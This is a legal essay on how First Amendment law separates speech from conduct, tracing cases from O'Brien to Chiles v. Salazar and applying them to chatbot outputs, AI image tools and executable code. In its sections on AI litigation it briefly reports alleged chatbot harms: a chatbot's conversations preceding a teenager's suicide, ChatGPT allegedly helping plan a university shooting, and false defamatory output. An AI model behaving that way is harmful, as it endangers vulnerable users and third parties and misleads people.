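# Speech or Conduct: How the First Amendment Bears on Regulating AI Outputs and Actions

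## How does First Amendment law tell speech from conduct?

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech," and courts hold state and local governments to the same limit. It does not bind private companies or individuals, and its text does not define "speech." Most laws govern conduct, such as driving, building or dispensing medicine. Courts normally require only that such a law have a rational basis, a standard the government almost always meets. A law that restricts speech can face a much harder test, so much depends on which kind of law the court thinks it is reviewing. It is often hard to tell, because people who speak are usually also doing something else, such as making a promise, picketing a shop or treating a patient. The distinction matters for AI systems because they now both write text and carry out actions, often by means of that same text.

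### Coverage, content and scrutiny

In a First Amendment case, a court first decides whether the Amendment applies to the activity (coverage) and then whether the challenged law violates the Amendment (protection). An activity can be covered but not protected. For example, a court may accept that burning a draft card is a kind of expression and still let the government jail the man who burned it.

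How much protection speech gets depends mostly on why the law applies to it. A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic or message. A content-neutral law applies regardless of either, as a 90-decibel limit does to a bullhorn at a demonstration. Content-based laws generally get strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can. Content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts are most hostile to viewpoint discrimination, where a content-based law favors one side of an argument, such as a ban on criticizing the draft that leaves people free to praise it. Governments may generally punish a few long-recognized categories of speech, including fraud, defamation, threats and incitement,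 for their content without passing strict scrutiny.

### Acts that carry a message

On March 31, 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft cards on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. O'Brien told FBI agents that he knew he was breaking federal law, and later told the jury that he wanted other people to reconsider their view of the armed forces and the draft. In 1965, Congress had added the words "knowingly destroys, knowingly mutilates" to a statute against forging or altering the cards. A regulation already required men to carry their cards at all times, and an appeals court concluded that the new words did nothing except single out protesters.

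The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), disagreed and reinstated his original sentence. It would not accept that a "limitless variety of conduct" turns into speech whenever the actor means to express an idea. But it did not rest the decision there. It assumed that the burning had enough of a message to bring in the First Amendment, and went on to whether the government could punish it anyway. The test it used has four steps, and the card-burning law passed all of them:

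1. The regulation must lie within the government's constitutional power. Congress may raise armies, and so it may register men for service and issue them cards.
2. The regulation must further an important or substantial interest. The cards proved that a man had registered, helped him and his local draft board to communicate, and reminded him to report a new address or a change in status.
3. That interest must have nothing to do with suppressing expression. The law covered a card torn up at home as fully as one burned before a crowd, and O'Brien's offense was to deprive the draft system of the card.
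4. The incidental limit on speech must be no greater than the interest requires. The Court thought the provision narrow, since it protected the cards and went no further.

The third step does most to separate laws aimed at conduct from laws aimed at speech. The government would have had the same reason to punish O'Brien for burning his draft card if the act had carried no message. Had Congress banned only contemptuous burning, its reason would have depended on the message, and the law would have faced strict scrutiny. The justices held that a bad motive in Congress was no ground for striking down an otherwise valid law. Courts have since applied the test in cases that don't involve protest, including disputes over computer code.

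The Supreme Court did not decide in *O'Brien* how much of a message an act needs before the First Amendment covers it, but it gave a working answer in *Spence v. Washington* (1974). In May 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the killings at Kent State University, a college student hung an American flag upside down from his apartment window with a peace symbol on it in removable black tape. Washington State convicted him under a law against putting marks on the flag, and the Court reversed. It treated the display as expression because he meant to convey a particular message and people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it in the circumstances. Courts still usually start with intent and likely understanding when they decide what counts as expressive conduct.

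A group of law schools later pushed that idea too far in a dispute over military recruiting. They restricted military recruiters' access to their students because they objected to "Don't Ask, Don't Tell," the military's policy on gay service members. A federal statute, the Solomon Amendment, withheld funds from a university if any part of it gave military recruiters less access than it gave other employers. The schools argued that restricting recruiters was a form of expression, and an appeals court ruled that the statute probably violated the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006).

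The statute regulated conduct by requiring schools to let recruiters in on equal terms, and the schools could still say whatever they liked about the policy. The U.S. Supreme Court found that excluding recruiters, unlike burning a flag, was not inherently expressive. Someone who sees army recruiters interviewing students off campus cannot tell whether the school disapproves of the army or has run out of rooms unless the school explains. If an explanation were enough to make an act expressive, anybody could bring any act under the First Amendment by talking about it. The Court gave the example of a person who announces that he is withholding his income tax to protest against the tax authorities. Equal access did require some speech from the schools, since one that sent out emails for other employers had to send them for the army too. The Court treated that speech as incidental to a rule about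 conduct, much as a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only."

### Words treated as part of a crime

O'Brien and the law schools claimed that their acts were speech. Governments often claim the reverse, that somebody's words are really an act, and they usually cite *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). Union members picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. Agreeing to stop would have broken Missouri's law against restraints of trade, and the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the picketing even though it was peaceful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that people had rarely claimed immunity for words that were "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute."

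This is plainly right in part, since fraud does not become lawful just because it is carried out with words. But it is hard to say where the principle stops applying. *Speech as Conduct* (2005), by Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, describes how judges and officials had invoked *Giboney* against a manual for contract killers, doctors who recommended marijuana to patients, a restaurant chain with a racially offensive name, and a humane society that called for a tourist boycott of a county over the state of its dog pound.

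### When a general law reaches a message

*Giboney* is only one of the arguments that Volokh attacks. He first argues that a generally applicable law, one that covers a kind of act or harm whether or not anybody speaks, can abridge speech even if it never mentions speech. Examples include laws on negligence, aiding and abetting, and obstruction of justice. He says a court has to look at what triggers the law in the particular case.

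His example is the Espionage Act of 1917, which made it a crime to willfully obstruct military recruitment. Someone could do that by burning a recruiting office, which is purely conduct. Protesters could also do it by shouting through bullhorns outside the windows until the staff cannot work. That is speech, but the harm comes from the noise, and the law would apply in the same way whatever they said. Handing out antiwar leaflets can cause the same harm, but only because of what the leaflets say, and only so far as readers find them convincing. In that case the statute is, in his phrase, "content-based as applied," and it should get the same scrutiny as a law that bans antiwar leaflets by name. In *Schenck*, *Frohwerk* and *Debs*, all decided in 1919, the Court upheld convictions under this provision for antiwar speeches and writings. Lawyers now generally think those decisions were wrong.

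Volokh argues that the modern Court has followed his rule many times without stating it. The tort of inflicting emotional distress covers cruel practical jokes as well as cruel words, but in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Court barred its use against a vulgar satire of a famous preacher. The tort of interfering with a business covers physical attacks on its customers, but in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the Court barred liability for speech that persuaded Black residents to boycott white-owned stores. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Court held that a breach-of-the-peace law that applied to fighting could not be used to punish a man for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan about the draft. The same rules could have applied to loud bullhorns at the preacher's house or a crowd blocking a store's door.

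He gives two reasons why the source of the harm should matter so much, even when the law, the legislators' motives and the fact of a burden on speech are the same. First, people speak to persuade and inform, so a government that punishes them for succeeding interferes with what the right mainly protects. The second reason is practical. A noise limit or a litter rule leaves speakers other ways to make their point, and if it goes too far, it will annoy speakers of all political views, who can get it repealed. By contrast, a law against causing harm by persuasion applies to the idea in every medium, and the people it silences tend to be few and unpopular.

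This puts Volokh at odds with scholars, including Elena Kagan before she joined the Court, who see First Amendment law mainly as a way of catching bad legislative motives. He replies that the drafters of the Espionage Act may have sincerely wanted to protect recruitment from every kind of interference, with no wish to censor anybody, but their law would still have been unconstitutional when prosecutors used it against leaflets.

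The most difficult precedent for him is *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which a newspaper publisher broke a promise to keep a source's name secret and the source sued. The Court said that generally applicable laws do not violate the First Amendment merely because they incidentally affect news reporting. He reads "generally applicable" there to mean neutral toward the press, so reporters get no exemption from rules that bind everyone. The Court's examples of such laws support his reading because they include copyright law, which mostly regulates expression. The Court justified liability for the speech itself on a separate ground, that the publisher had promised not to name the source. Under his rule, the government can still win by showing that the words fall within an exception, such as the one for threats, or that the law passes strict scrutiny.

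He then finds no sound meaning for *Giboney*'s phrase "course of conduct." If it refers to the noise or obstruction that comes with speech, *O'Brien* already deals with that, and the ice company's complaint was about what the pickets demanded. If it refers to any speech that breaks a law, a legislature could turn speech into conduct by banning it. If it refers to speech that leads other people to break the law, it conflicts with *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets a government punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker intends imminent lawless action and is likely to bring it about. If it refers only to threats, or only to picketing, which the Court has long protected less than leaflets, it has no bearing on murder manuals or medical advice.

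In 1978, the Court cited *Giboney* in letting Ohio discipline a lawyer who had solicited paying clients face to face, but in a companion case it protected a lawyer who had written to offer free representation in a politically charged case. Solicitation played the same part in both "courses of conduct," so something else must explain the different outcomes. Volokh would drop the course-of-conduct doctrine and have courts admit that laws against perjury, solicitation and conspiracy restrict speech, then work out for each one why the restriction is justified and how far it may go.

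Kent Greenawalt, a legal scholar, had given the opposing view a more careful form in *Speech, Crime, and the Uses of Language* (1989). He separates utterances that assert facts or values from those that change what people owe one another, which he calls "situation-altering utterances." Saying "I'll raise my prices if you raise yours" itself changes somebody's obligations, under conventions that speaker and listener share, rather than describing anything. The same is true of a promise to help with a robbery, a boss's order, or "I will" at a wedding. Greenawalt argues that such utterances are ways of doing things, so agreements, offers and orders fall outside the principle of free speech altogether. In the terms used above, they lack coverage, and the government never has to justify its rules about them.

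Volokh replies that the category is small. Instructions for committing a crime assert facts, and offensive remarks generally assert opinions. Greenawalt himself treats both as speech, so his theory doesn't support calling a murder manual conduct. Volokh also objects to the theory itself, because plenty of ordinary speech changes people's felt obligations just by being spoken. A man who declares that all soldiers in a war are murderers has committed himself, in most people's eyes, to staying out of it. A scientist faced with a serious published criticism ought, by the customs of the field, to answer. Neither the declaration nor the criticism looks like conduct. On agreements and offers, though, Volokh admits that he shares Greenawalt's conclusion without a full explanation of his own, and that readers may discount his criticism for that reason. They have some reason to, since anyone who insists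 that a criminal conspiracy consists of speech should explain why the state may punish it.

### Talk therapy and *Chiles v. Salazar*

Since 2005 the Court has moved considerably toward recognizing that laws can be content-based as applied. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal ban on giving "material support" to certain foreign terrorist organizations. The plaintiffs wanted to train some of these groups in skills such as using international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the ban addressed conduct. The Court agreed that it often might, but these plaintiffs triggered the ban by communicating a message, so the Court reviewed it as a content-based restriction on speech. The government still won, because a majority accepted that even peaceful training could help such groups. Classifying a law as a speech restriction determines how closely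 a court reviews it, but the court may still uphold the law.

The fullest recent statement of the distinction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. The case concerned a 2019 Colorado law that forbids licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" on minors, defined as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The law expressly permits acceptance and support for a client's identity exploration, and assistance to a client undergoing gender transition. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor who only talks with her clients, some of whom want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. She objected to the law as it applied to conversation, but did not dispute Colorado's power to ban physical techniques such as electric shocks. Two lower courts refused to block the law,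 reasoning that it regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally.

The Court ruled eight to one for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that her words do not become conduct just because the state calls them a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality." He relied on *Cohen* and *Humanitarian Law Project* to explain that even when a law mostly regulates conduct, a court must ask whether it regulates speech in the case at hand. This law did regulate Chiles's speech, and it also favored one viewpoint, since she could help a client accept a gay identity but not help the same client try to change it.

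Colorado's main fallback argument was that any limit on speech was incidental to a rule about medical care. The majority answered that a limit on speech is incidental in only two situations. The first is when the speech is bound up with separately unlawful conduct, such as a traditional crime, as an offer to sell contraband is. The second is when the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires is applied to a protester burning a flag. The first did not apply because Chiles's clients were free to make the changes they wanted to discuss with her, and the second did not apply because Colorado objected to what she said. The first situation is a narrower version of the *Giboney* doctrine, and the majority cited that case alongside a brief that Volokh had filed. The doctrine, which Volokh once wanted to discard, survives, but a government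 that relies on it must now identify an offense that exists apart from the words.

The majority also found no tradition that would exempt the law. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court had refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection, though it allowed for laws that require some factual disclosures in commercial speech and for rules on conduct that incidentally burden speech. Colorado pointed to the long history of medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice suits. The Court replied that licensing laws had traditionally addressed a practitioner's qualifications, that the first state bill to license counselors came only in 1976, and that informed-consent rules accompany a separate physical procedure. Gorsuch added that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder. On Colorado's theory, a state could probably have banned counselors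 at that time from affirming gay clients.

The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter standard, rather than striking the law down themselves (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*). A law that discriminates by viewpoint hardly ever meets that standard.

Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed but wrote separately to distinguish laws that take a side from laws that don't (reprinted with the dissent in Barnett and Blackman, 2026, *Constitutional Law*). She noted that a law doing the reverse of Colorado's, banning therapy that affirms a gay or transgender identity, would fail for the same reason. But a law that restricted what counselors say about a subject without preferring a side would raise a "different and more difficult question." Content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny, but in her view the Court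 has often relaxed it where there is no realistic chance that officials are suppressing ideas. Her approach reflects her long-standing interest in government motive and leaves more room than Volokh's rule would for regulating what professionals say.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone, thought the majority had mistaken speech used as medical treatment for the expression of an opinion. Chiles could praise conversion therapy in public and even recommend it to patients, but she could not perform it on a child. Jackson saw no reason why a state's power over harmful treatment should depend on whether the provider uses words or a scalpel. She read *NIFLA* as support because it had distinguished an earlier decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which upheld rules on what doctors must tell patients as part of the practice of medicine. She also doubted that Kagan's viewpoint-neutral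 laws exist in this field. Standards of care, in her view, inherently favor some viewpoints over others. For example, a state may forbid a doctor to encourage suicide, or a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less. Kagan answered in a footnote that several of the laws Jackson listed as endangered were viewpoint-neutral.

Jackson's examples are the hardest challenge for the majority because the harm in each comes from what the professional says. The majority comes closest to answering them when it discusses malpractice. A patient who sues must prove a breach of duty and an injury that the breach caused, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought this burden of proof leaves breathing room for speech. Colorado, by contrast, could fine a counselor or take away her license for expressing the forbidden view even if no one was injured. On that reasoning, a counselor whose words harm a patient can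 still be sued afterward, but a rule that forbids the conversation in advance is much harder to defend.

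## Are the words and images that AI systems produce protected speech?

Kaley Chiles chose what to say to her clients, but no person picks each word a chatbot produces in a similar conversation. A court must therefore first decide whether anyone's freedom of speech is at stake. The chatbot itself is not a serious candidate for First Amendment rights. FIRE (2025), a free-speech nonprofit, told a Florida court that it knew of no party in any case who had claimed such rights for an AI system.

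Any right would belong to the developer that built the model, the user who prompted it, or the person who reads the result. If a campaign volunteer has a chatbot draft a leaflet, then prints it and hands it out, the leaflet is her speech on almost any theory, because she has adopted it as her own. It is much harder to say whose speech an answer is when only the person who asked for it sees it. One of the first rulings on AI output concerned private conversations of that kind.

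### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after long use of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. According to the complaint, he died moments after telling a chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones* that he would "come home right now" (Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*, 2025). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, with claims including negligence and product liability.

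The company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that courts had consistently thrown out negligence and product claims over harmful speech, and that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. Courthouse News reported that the company's precedents included failed suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia answered that expression requires an intent to convey a message and that a language model has no intentions, and the company replied that courts need not look for such an intent in "pure speech." The company had a point, because courts developed the test for cases about conduct involving flags and draft cards, and they do not ask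 a poet to prove that readers will grasp a particular message. But a poem has a human author, and Garcia's real objection was that nobody had written the chatbot's words.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that runs a chatbot.) The company had to show that Character.AI resembled games and other protected media in the respects that make those media expressive, and she did not think a general resemblance was enough. WUFT (2025) reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage."

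Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court explained that social media companies engage in expression when they decide which posts to show and how to arrange them. Barrett agreed. If people at a platform decide that certain views don't belong there and write an algorithm to remove them, the algorithm carries out their choice. But she asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice at all if the owners instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model work out what is hateful. She left the question open, and it concerned software that removes other people's posts. Conway applied the same doubt to sentences that software writes.

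Conway accepted that users have a right to receive speech and that the company could assert it on their behalf. This did not help the company at that stage, because the right applies only if what users receive is speech. She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, rather than the ideas or expressions within it. That distinction will be hard to maintain at trial whenever the alleged defect is that a chatbot says dangerous things.

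Some press reports overstated Conway's order by saying she ruled that the output was not speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the heading of that part of the order includes the words "at this stage." She also had to take Garcia's allegations as true. FIRE supported an immediate appeal, as did the digital-rights groups CDT and EFF in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had addressed the question, and Conway's order does not bind other judges.

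### The developer's claim

Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* that an AI company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets the model's objectives and designs its guardrails, much as a newspaper editor or parade organizer does. In his view, *Moody* protects these choices, and Barrett's search for a human choice behind each output is legally wrong and unworkable. FIRE makes a related argument based on appeals court rulings, including one about a ban on tattoo parlors, that refused to separate the making of speech from the finished product. It argues that a developer's training decisions are part of how the text gets made.

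Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). A general-purpose model can produce almost anything, including essays for and against the same proposition, so in his view its developer communicates neither. The company may well have views about what makes a good chatbot, but a reader who asks for a defense of monarchy does not learn from the answer what the company thinks of monarchy.

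Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar result for a different reason in *Speech Certainty* (2025). They propose that something is a person's speech only if that person knows what they said when they said it. Courts never had to state this condition because human speakers always met it. Someone who writes a conventional program can also meet it, because the rules they wrote determine what the program will display. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from data, so its makers cannot be certain what it will produce, and on this view its output isn't their speech.

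The condition looks too strict. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade although they had let in marchers with little scrutiny of their messages. Composers have also written music that leaves the notes to chance. Austin and Levy can reply that an organizer could have checked every banner, whereas no developer could read every answer in advance. But their rule treats all outputs alike, even though developers control some much more than others. If a company trains its model to refuse requests for racist jokes, the model is carrying out a person's decision, much like the algorithm in Barrett's example that applies its owners' policy. A recipe the model suggests for leftover rice reflects a person's decision much less directly. The developer's claim is therefore strongest against a law that would dictate a model's values or forbid its refusals, and weakest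 where a victim sues over an answer that the company never wanted.

### Users and readers

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), put more weight on the rights of people who use AI than on those of the companies. Users have a right to speak, and they use models to produce their own messages, just as they use cameras and word processors. They also have a right to listen. FIRE adds that a user who steers a conversation over many turns puts some of their own expression into the result. Salib answers that a prompt may be the user's speech even if the model's reply is not, just as someone who looks something up in an encyclopedia has not written the entry.

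Most defenders of protection now start with the right to listen, which does not depend on this dispute about authorship. The leading precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the addressee's rights, not the foreign publisher's. Barthold lists similar cases, including one that protected a man's right to possess obscene films at home. He concludes that if Americans may receive the views of any crank or hostile government, they may receive information from a language model.

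He also uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to argue that a state cannot get around readers' right to receive what AI companies produce by restricting the companies instead. Los Angeles had similarly made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that a bookseller would then stock only books he had inspected, which would limit what the public could read.

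The weak point in the argument is that the material in every one of those cases had a human author. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), which Barthold cites for the public's interest in drug prices, the Court also wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker." Salib can accept these precedents and still argue that they protect access to communication and that a model's output is not communication. Volokh and his coauthors would reply that the text has the same value to the reader whether a person or a model wrote it. That is plausible for an explanation of tax law or an argument about abortion. But if the right extended to every useful source of information, it would be hard to explain why it does not cover a compass or a blood test.

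Each side's preferred rule gives uncomfortable results in some cases. A court that follows Salib must still decide whether a statute may forbid chatbots to criticize the governor. Salib would apply milder tests than strict scrutiny, but he thinks governments would still face limits, since restricting outputs can also burden what people say and hear. Few judges would want to uphold that statute under any test, and Justice Kagan's concern with official motives offers a reason to strike it down without deciding who the speaker is. A court that treats every output as fully protected, however, must review an ordinary safety rule about medication doses as if it were censorship. The listener's right seems to merit some weight in both cases, and more where the law suppresses an opinion.

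### Regulating the tool instead of the image

A legislature may try to avoid these questions by regulating the technology. Minnesota did so in 2026 with *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which bans "nudification" technology. The law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from nudifying images for users or letting users do it themselves. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. Services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user are exempt.

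Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits and generates images, sued over Minnesota's nudification law on July 27, five days before it took effect, calling it an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, the law's list of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the breast, so xAI argued that the ban could cover shirtless men, swimwear and a satirical picture of two governors as sumo wrestlers.

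The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) replies first that any speech belongs to xAI's users, because xAI had described its tool's output as images "that users create." The state also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because it says it forbids nudification and has sued a user over it, which puts its interests in conflict with theirs. Conway had let Character Technologies assert its users' rights, but that company wanted its users to have the conversations at issue.

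The state then argued that the law regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature. It compared nudification software to lock picks, which are not expressive even if a burglar uses them to break into a bookstore. It also cited rulings on functional code, such as *Corley* and *Defense Distributed*. The exemption for human skill supports this reading, because a user may still make the same picture by hand in Photoshop. The state therefore asked for intermediate scrutiny.

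The argument is clever but probably wrong about the level of scrutiny. Whether Grok Imagine has broken this law depends on what the picture shows. The same feature can legally put a person in front of a mountain but cannot legally remove the person's shirt. Similarly, a law that barred printing presses from producing atheist tracts would regulate content even if people could still copy the tracts by hand. The state also pointed to its purpose of preventing abuse rather than suppressing ideas, but the Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a good motive does not save a law that is content-based on its face.

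The law could survive even if the state loses that argument. Child pornography and obscenity lack protection anyway, and xAI concedes that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of real people without consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against distributing private sexual images even under strict scrutiny. But that law punished people who spread an image when they knew, or should have known, that the person in it did not consent. The nudification ban has no exception for consent and applies as soon as the tool makes the image. The state answers that the indignity occurs when the image is created, and that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photo. It also says that the law doesn't cover satire because nobody would believe it, but that argument is weaker for a convincing image, such as a realistic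 picture of a politician in swimming trunks.

xAI also objects that a company can owe the penalty without knowing about the image or intending it. Barthold's point about booksellers applies here, since a company facing $500,000 per image may well block many lawful pictures to be safe. The state replies that xAI already detects abuse on a large scale. By the company's own count, it suspended more than 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made over 70,000 reports to a national center for missing and exploited children. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, sees the appeal as a chance for the courts to settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

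No court has yet ruled on the constitutional question in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban. The U.S. Justice Department filed a statement on August 18 warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no side on xAI's request for an injunction, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law because xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited almost three months to sue. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would address them when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses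 Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted. The judges may have thought xAI was likely to win on free speech, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The appeal was still pending in early November.

### Suing over what a chatbot said

Most people who say a chatbot harmed them have no specific statute to sue under, so they rely on general negligence and product liability law. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The suit is at an early stage.

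Calling a chatbot's answers "conduct" will not settle much by itself. If a jury would hold OpenAI liable because of the information in ChatGPT's answers, then negligence law is content-based as applied, as Volokh used the term in *Speech as Conduct*, and *Chiles* supports him. This argument assumes that the answers are speech, which Conway was not ready to hold. A plaintiff can reduce the First Amendment problem by basing the claim on something other than the words. A claim that a company did not check a child's age, or ignored warnings that a user was planning violence, depends less on what the chatbot said.

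Companies will also cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The judges said that even if they had been tempted to create such a duty, the "gentle tug of the First Amendment" would have held them back.

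*Winter* is of limited help to AI companies. The court distinguished earlier decisions that had treated aeronautical charts as products, because a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use one. It added that software might also count as a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photo resembles both the guide and the compass in some ways. Putnam had also published somebody else's book, whereas an AI company's own system composes the answer. The decision interpreted state tort law with the First Amendment in mind, so a court in Florida is free to disagree.

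Even if a court treats AI output as fully covered by the First Amendment, it can allow liability under the established exceptions. Defamation is the most straightforward exception because it concerns false statements that damage a reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after a journalist received ChatGPT output falsely stating that someone had accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds, including that the journalist had not believed the claim and that the host had not proved fault.

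Fault is harder to establish for the other exceptions. A true threat requires a speaker who at least recklessly disregards the risk that the words will frighten someone, and incitement requires intent under *Brandenburg*. A model has no state of mind that a court would recognize, and its developer usually doesn't know about the conversation. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI company is unlikely to concede that, so a plaintiff would have to prove what the company knew about the user and when.

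## When does code, or an AI agent's command, count as conduct?

The murder manual in *Rice* harmed nobody until a man read it and decided to follow it. A programmer can read computer code to learn how it works, but a computer can also execute it within a second, without anyone reading it or deciding to follow it. The commands of an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software, are also executable text. When an agent deletes a folder or books a flight, its model writes a line of text, and other software executes it rather than just displaying it.

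Since the 1990s, federal appeals courts have looked for a position between holding that the First Amendment covers all code, which would make every law against computer viruses a restriction on speech, and holding that it covers none, which would let a government forbid a mathematician to publish an algorithm. In 2026, one of these courts openly disagreed with another.

### Encryption code and export licenses

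Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, exporting it generally required a federal license, and the rules came to treat posting it on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm and sued in 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled the next year that source code was speech, the first ruling of its kind. She then held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes publication depend on official permission.

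Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, in a language such as Java. Other software converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. On May 6, 1999, two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with Patel about encryption source code. The evidence showed that cryptographers used this code to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge thought source code was a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics could also learn from it.

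The ruling had wide effects because the panel also held that courts could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products, as the Department of Justice explained in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). The Ninth Circuit granted the rehearing in Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrawing the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. Those judges never heard it because the government loosened its rules first, and in 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein lacked standing to continue. People still cite *Bernstein* for the idea that "code is speech," but the withdrawn 1999 opinion does not bind any court.

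Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a more lasting result. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, including its code, without a license, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Boyce Martin's opinion compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

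"Protects" in that sentence means what lawyers now usually call coverage, since Martin did not decide that Junger should win. He wrote that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. He called for intermediate scrutiny, under which the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The record did not settle whether national security justified the rule, and the rules had since changed, so he sent the case back. *Junger* still binds courts in the Sixth Circuit on whether source code is covered, but it did not decide whether the government may require a license to publish source code.

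### Programs that open digital locks

The next dispute concerned DeCSS, a program that most interested people wanted to run rather than read. It unlocked encrypted DVDs, which made it easy to copy films. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted it online as both source and object code. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing tools designed to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order requiring him to take the program down and stop knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

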